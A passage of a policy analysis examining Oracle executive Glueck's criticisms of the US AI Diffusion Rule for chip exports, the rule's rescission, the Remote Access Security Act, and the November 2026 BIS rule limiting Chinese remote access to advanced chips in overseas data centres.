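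The requirement exists, but FedRAMP's *System and Services Acquisition*, in its 2026 version, applies the restriction on location to "all federal customer data". FedRAMP's 2024 template similarly requires, in the parent requirement SA-9, that outside services follow FedRAMP's controls if they process or store federal information. A data centre in São Paulo that serves Brazilian banks holds no American government data, so SA-9(5) would not require it to keep anything in the United States. Glueck himself wrote in January that FedRAMP High required American locations "for storage of U.S. government data", but he left out that qualification in February.

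The rule's text also counts against him. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required data centres to be "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High" and did not mention American soil. The rule also let a company put up to half its computing power abroad and required it to notify BIS before building in a new country. None of that would make sense if every data centre had to be in the United States. Microsoft had large plans abroad, so it would have been odd for it to ask to keep the security standards if they ruled out foreign data centres.

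BIS could have been clearer. Its public information page used the phrase "compliance with FedRAMP High for chips and data security", which sounds stricter than being consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP-accredited auditors would have had to certify each company every year, and a cautious auditor might have wanted written confirmation that SA-9(5) did not apply, which BIS could have given in one sentence.

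Glueck was on firmer ground about cost. Oracle had been through FedRAMP High, and he wrote that it was "not for the faint of heart". Most commercial data centres had never needed to meet it. On top of it, BIS wanted:

- no windows in the rooms where the servers were;
- guards on patrol around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- background checks on everyone with unescorted access, with closer vetting of people who had worked for Chinese companies;
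- a secure shipping plan for the chips, and safeguards against tampering once they arrived;
- proof that the company no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese suppliers.

These conditions applied to all of an approved company's data centres, including those in allied countries. Glueck was therefore right that "no restrictions" was a generous description of how the rule treated Tier 1. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the main requirements for buildings, cybersecurity and staff. They never had to try, and it is hard to say whether they could have met the requirements at hundreds of sites in a year.

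BIS answered one of Glueck's questions about the draft, which was what would happen when one company owned the chips and another ran the building. The owner of the chips would apply, and BIS might ask the other company for written assurances. The rule was less helpful on his question about replacing old equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that when a company needed a licence to replace a failed chip, the new chip would count against the country's cap. The exception for manufacturing did not cover repair or refurbishment.

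AI developers may have been unable to comply exactly with some of their duties. To decide whether a new model exceeded the threshold for the control on weights, a developer sometimes had to count the computation another model had used to generate the new model's training data. Patel and colleagues knew of no reliable way to count that computation and called doing so "technically challenging at best and infeasible at worst".

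### Oracle's stake

Patel and colleagues expected Oracle to lose the most from the percentage limits. They tracked data centres one by one and found that the major American cloud companies would keep well over half of their computing power in the United States and more than three quarters in Tier 1 for the next few years. Microsoft would be very close to the limit because of its plans in Malaysia, while Oracle was "way over the limitations".

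Malaysia was also a large part of Oracle's plans. In October 2024 the company announced it would invest more than $6.5 billion in a new group of cloud data centres there. Patel and colleagues put the cost of a 20,000-chip GB200 cluster at around $1 billion. If Oracle had spent a fifth of its Malaysian budget on GB200s at that price, it would have got 26,000 chips, equal to about 65,000 H100s. For those to make up no more than 7 percent of its computing power, Oracle would have needed around 930,000 H100 equivalents worldwide.

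Oracle might also have been able to build there under national validated status, which had fixed allowances for each country instead of the percentages. According to BIS's public information page, companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply for that status, "with certain limitations". Glueck did not discuss whether Oracle could have used it.

Oracle also had commercial reasons to care how Washington treated Chinese users of American clouds, a question Glueck's posts barely address. Oracle told investors in its 2024 annual report that its revenue and profit would suffer if it could no longer provide cloud services to TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance then owned. The warning was about an American law against TikTok, not chip controls, so it is not evidence that Oracle was renting restricted chips to Chinese developers in Malaysia.

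Oracle's position helps explain why Glueck wrote so much about the UVEU limits and so little about the parts of the rule that would have let other companies sell or buy more. It is also a reason to check his factual claims. Two of those that made the rule look most absurd, the three and a half countries and the requirement for American soil, are wrong or badly overstated. His objection to the percentages is arithmetically sound, but it is also the one from which Oracle stood to gain most, because percentage limits hurt companies with smaller American fleets and big plans abroad.

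## How the rule was made, withdrawn and replaced

Glueck objected to how BIS had written the rule as well as to its contents. He complained in all three of his posts that nobody had consulted industry, and in February he gave that as the main reason the rule was "ill conceived". But Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters in January 2025 that her agency had "taken pains" to consult companies and Congress, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. Sullivan said agencies had met several times over eight months and had considered companies' views each time.

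Both accounts could be true, because Glueck and the officials meant different things by consultation. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and respond to comments before issuing a final one. Congress has exempted export controls from that requirement, so BIS could issue an interim final rule, which has legal force before anyone comments on it. Sullivan's account does not rule out that companies gave officials their views for months without seeing the text. The Semiconductor Industry Association was more careful than Glueck, writing that BIS had acted "without formal industry consultation", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

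Raimondo also pointed to the 120 days the public had to comment, and said she expected the next administration to make changes as a result. The Washington Times (2025) noted that comment periods often last one or two months, though complex rules can take six or more. Glueck did not mention the 120 days in his February post. A month earlier, he had written that an interim final rule was "every bit final".

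He had a point. *Advanced Compute Resources*, a guidance page for exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms that the rule took effect on publication, 15 January, and that companies had 120 days before they had to comply. That period ended on 15 May, the day comments were due, so companies would have had to start obeying the rule before BIS could have read all their objections. BIS did schedule a public briefing, but for the day it published the rule.

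Officials said they could not wait because China and others would have stockpiled chips. One recalled that before earlier controls took effect, Huawei had bought enough chips for years of telecoms equipment. But the draft had leaked in December, and no one had to comply with the rule for four months, so buyers had time to stockpile anyway.

Glueck asked for a proposed rule instead, arguing that no AI crisis "can't wait 90 days". His 90 days was similar to the administration's 120. But if Trump's officials had done nothing, a proposed rule would never have taken effect, while the interim final rule would have bound companies in May.

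### The announcement of May 2025

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and would issue a replacement "in the future". It gave no date for either and did not describe the replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

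The department's two reasons were that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Glueck had made both complaints, writing at length about the cost of compliance and mocking a list that put Israel in the same category as Yemen. But the announcement omits his main argument, that buyers would turn to China, as well as the percentage limits and the lack of consultation.

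The same day, BIS issued guidance that addressed Chinese competition by making Huawei's chips legally risky to buy, whereas Glueck had wanted American companies to beat Huawei by selling more. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS would presume that certain Huawei Ascend chips had been made in breach of American export rules, so anyone who bought, sold or used them might be breaking those rules too. Malaysia nevertheless considered Huawei's chips in 2026.

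Two more documents addressed ways around the export controls. One warned that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The other listed signs of smuggling, such as a buyer whose address is a law office.

### Eighteen months on the books

The instruction not to enforce the rule did not repeal it, and the worldwide licence requirement stayed in American export law until BIS removed the text on 19 November 2026. Baker McKenzie advised that the announcement seemed to put companies back where they had been before January 2025, but companies acting on that reading had to rely on a press release over the regulations. The Federal Register (2025) entry for the rule links to a planned regulation called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion",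 but BIS eventually rescinded the rule as part of a different one.

The greatest uncertainty was about the parts of the rule that companies found useful or that repeated older BIS guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says it was unclear whether those parts still applied. For example, the rule had introduced the exception for moving chips between factories, so a chip maker could reasonably wonder whether that exception was still in force.

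Meanwhile, BIS loosened its policy on China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. For ten months, the regulations therefore still capped chip sales to Portugal on paper while BIS was willing to consider individual sales of those chips to China.

The administration negotiated with individual Gulf governments. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the May announcement. Later that month, OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

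200 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, assuming the power use and performance of Nvidia's GB200 racks and a fifth of the electricity set aside for cooling. That is four times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic country cap, though G42 might have stayed within the allowance for a national validated company at the end of 2026. The full gigawatt would power the equivalent of about a million H100s, roughly three times what one such company could have had in 2027. Oracle was therefore part of a project that its partners would probably have had to shrink or divide among several approved companies under the old rule.

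### The Remote Access Security Act

The withdrawal left renting chips to Chinese companies largely unregulated. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

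The Remote Access Security Act would change this by bringing remote access under the main export control law. The House passed its version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version, *S. 3519* (2025), in December 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The *Remote Access Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action on it since.

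On 3 June, Glueck attacked the Senate bill in *How we win* (2026). He argued that AI is a contest of scale and that Washington cannot treat American technology as scarce, because Chinese chips and models are "perhaps a product cycle or two behind at best". In his view, data centres cost so much that companies need revenue from the whole world to build them, and the companies that earn it can build more, improve their products and set the standards. The rest of the argument, including the comparison with Huawei's success in telecoms, comes from his earlier posts.

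However, Glueck had become much less confident about the American lead. In December 2024 he had called the lead in cloud computing "currently insurmountable". His earlier posts were also mainly about customers in countries like Brazil and India, while the bill concerned Chinese companies that rent American chips.

Chinese companies are the most likely buyers of Huawei's chips, so cutting them off from American clouds would probably lead some of them to buy from Huawei. In 2026, however, Huawei was short of memory, so more orders would not have let it make many more chips that year. The money could still have helped it expand later.

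Glueck estimated that the bill would shut American infrastructure out of "somewhere between 30 to 45 percent of the global market". He argued that the United States could then never reach 80 percent of the world's computing power, the target that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had suggested. The arithmetic is right, since at most 70 percent would remain, but Glueck gave no source or calculation for his estimate. He had also given none for his 2025 claim that American firms would lose 80 percent of the chip market. For the new estimate to be right, the customers covered by the bill would have to account for about a third or more of world demand. Some of that demand is inside China, where many companies already use Chinese clouds.

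Glueck also wrote that the bill prohibits all cloud services, all Chinese customers and any other customer that employs a Chinese national. Published summaries describe a narrower bill. BillTrack50 says the House version covers access that poses a serious national security risk and lets the commerce secretary regulate it, which is not the same as banning it. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3519* says the Senate version covers "foreign persons of concern" and items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of controlled goods and technology. Glueck's complaint that the bill does not mention GPUs or any amount of computing power is stronger, since a future administration could use such a broad power for much more than AI clusters.

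Supporters of controls on remote access argue that if a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, renting it to the same company for the same work defeats the purpose of the ban. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said China should not be able to get round the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", as IANS (2026) reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*. He and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, were presenting a milder bill that would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily. Glueck did not answer the argument about renting in his post. He accepted that Washington should keep the most advanced capabilities from China's military and intelligence services, but did not explain how a cloud company would know which of its Chinese customers were working for them.

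### The November 2026 rule

The administration did not wait for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

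The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". A footnote explains that an executive order requires the new term. It means ordinary AI, not systems more capable than people.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries:

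12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 H100s

That is a little over four of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as a unit. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips and goes over the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. BIS will consider each application on its merits.

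The licence covers supplying the chips to the data centre, so BIS did not have to declare that renting them out is an export. This also means the control applies to data centres abroad but not to those in the United States. Glueck had complained in June that the Senate bill would forbid serving a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore but allow the same service from Virginia, and the new rule has the same gap.

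Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in shopping and social media apps, are exempt. ByteDance's reported 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia are well over 100 times the limit, so the company running them would need a licence unless the chips served only recommender systems. The replacement is therefore stricter on remote access than the old rule, which would have let an approved company rent out those chips for running models.

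The new rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, which Stan says must happen monthly.

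This arrangement is much better for Oracle than the percentage limits were. Oracle can put as many chips in Malaysia as it likes, provided it stays within the limit on Chinese customers or gets a licence to exceed it. Malaysian and French cloud companies need licences for their chips, although under the old rule a French company could have applied for the same universal approval as Oracle.

BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, its country caps and the control on model weights. It kept the exception for moving chips between factories and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that reach, a chip made in Taiwan might not need a licence even when the same chip shipped from Texas would.

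### What Glueck asked for

Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the whole rule, and in practice BIS did so within four months of publishing it. The formal repeal took another 18 months and left in place little of what he had complained about.

Glueck wanted a proposed rule that industry could comment on first, but the November rule is another interim final rule, and companies had less time to prepare than in 2025. Most of it took effect on publication, though data centres with existing Chinese customers got 90 days and some shipments already on their way got 30. Companies had 60 days after publication to comment. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies that must comply, writes that some of the changes were not generally expected and that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

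Glueck got part of the narrow targeting he wanted. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, in *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), had read the May announcement as a move towards "more tailored, risk-based controls", and the new rule names particular customers and countries, whereas the old one started from worldwide controls. It also exempts recommender systems, which Glueck had listed in January 2025 among the uses that threatened nobody. But the main test is where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese airline that used 800 H100s in Singapore to answer passengers' questions would be over the limit, however harmless the work. Glueck had condemned this kind of test five months earlier. Moolenaar, who had urged BIS to go ahead with the original rule, welcomed the new one in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

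There is little evidence that Glueck's posts caused any of this. BIS's press releases on the withdrawal and replacement do not mention him or Oracle. People following the debate in Washington had a good chance of seeing his January post, though, because the Washington Times quoted it at length in its report on the rule.

Many others also opposed the rule. Nvidia said officials had drafted it "in secret", and Microsoft opposed the caps. Six trade associations, including those for chip makers, manufacturers and the wider technology industry, complained in a joint letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council (2025) of rules made "absent industry consultation". The Information Technology Industry Council asked the incoming administration to withdraw the rule three weeks before Glueck did so in his February post. Foreign governments protested too, and Trump had already promised to undo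 Biden's main executive order on AI.

The timing of one change fits his account. Eight days after Glueck attacked the draft's deadline, BIS doubled the time companies had to comply. But the chip industry was objecting to the draft the same week Glueck did, and Raimondo said the administration had chosen a 120-day comment period so that its successor could hear from companies and foreign partners.
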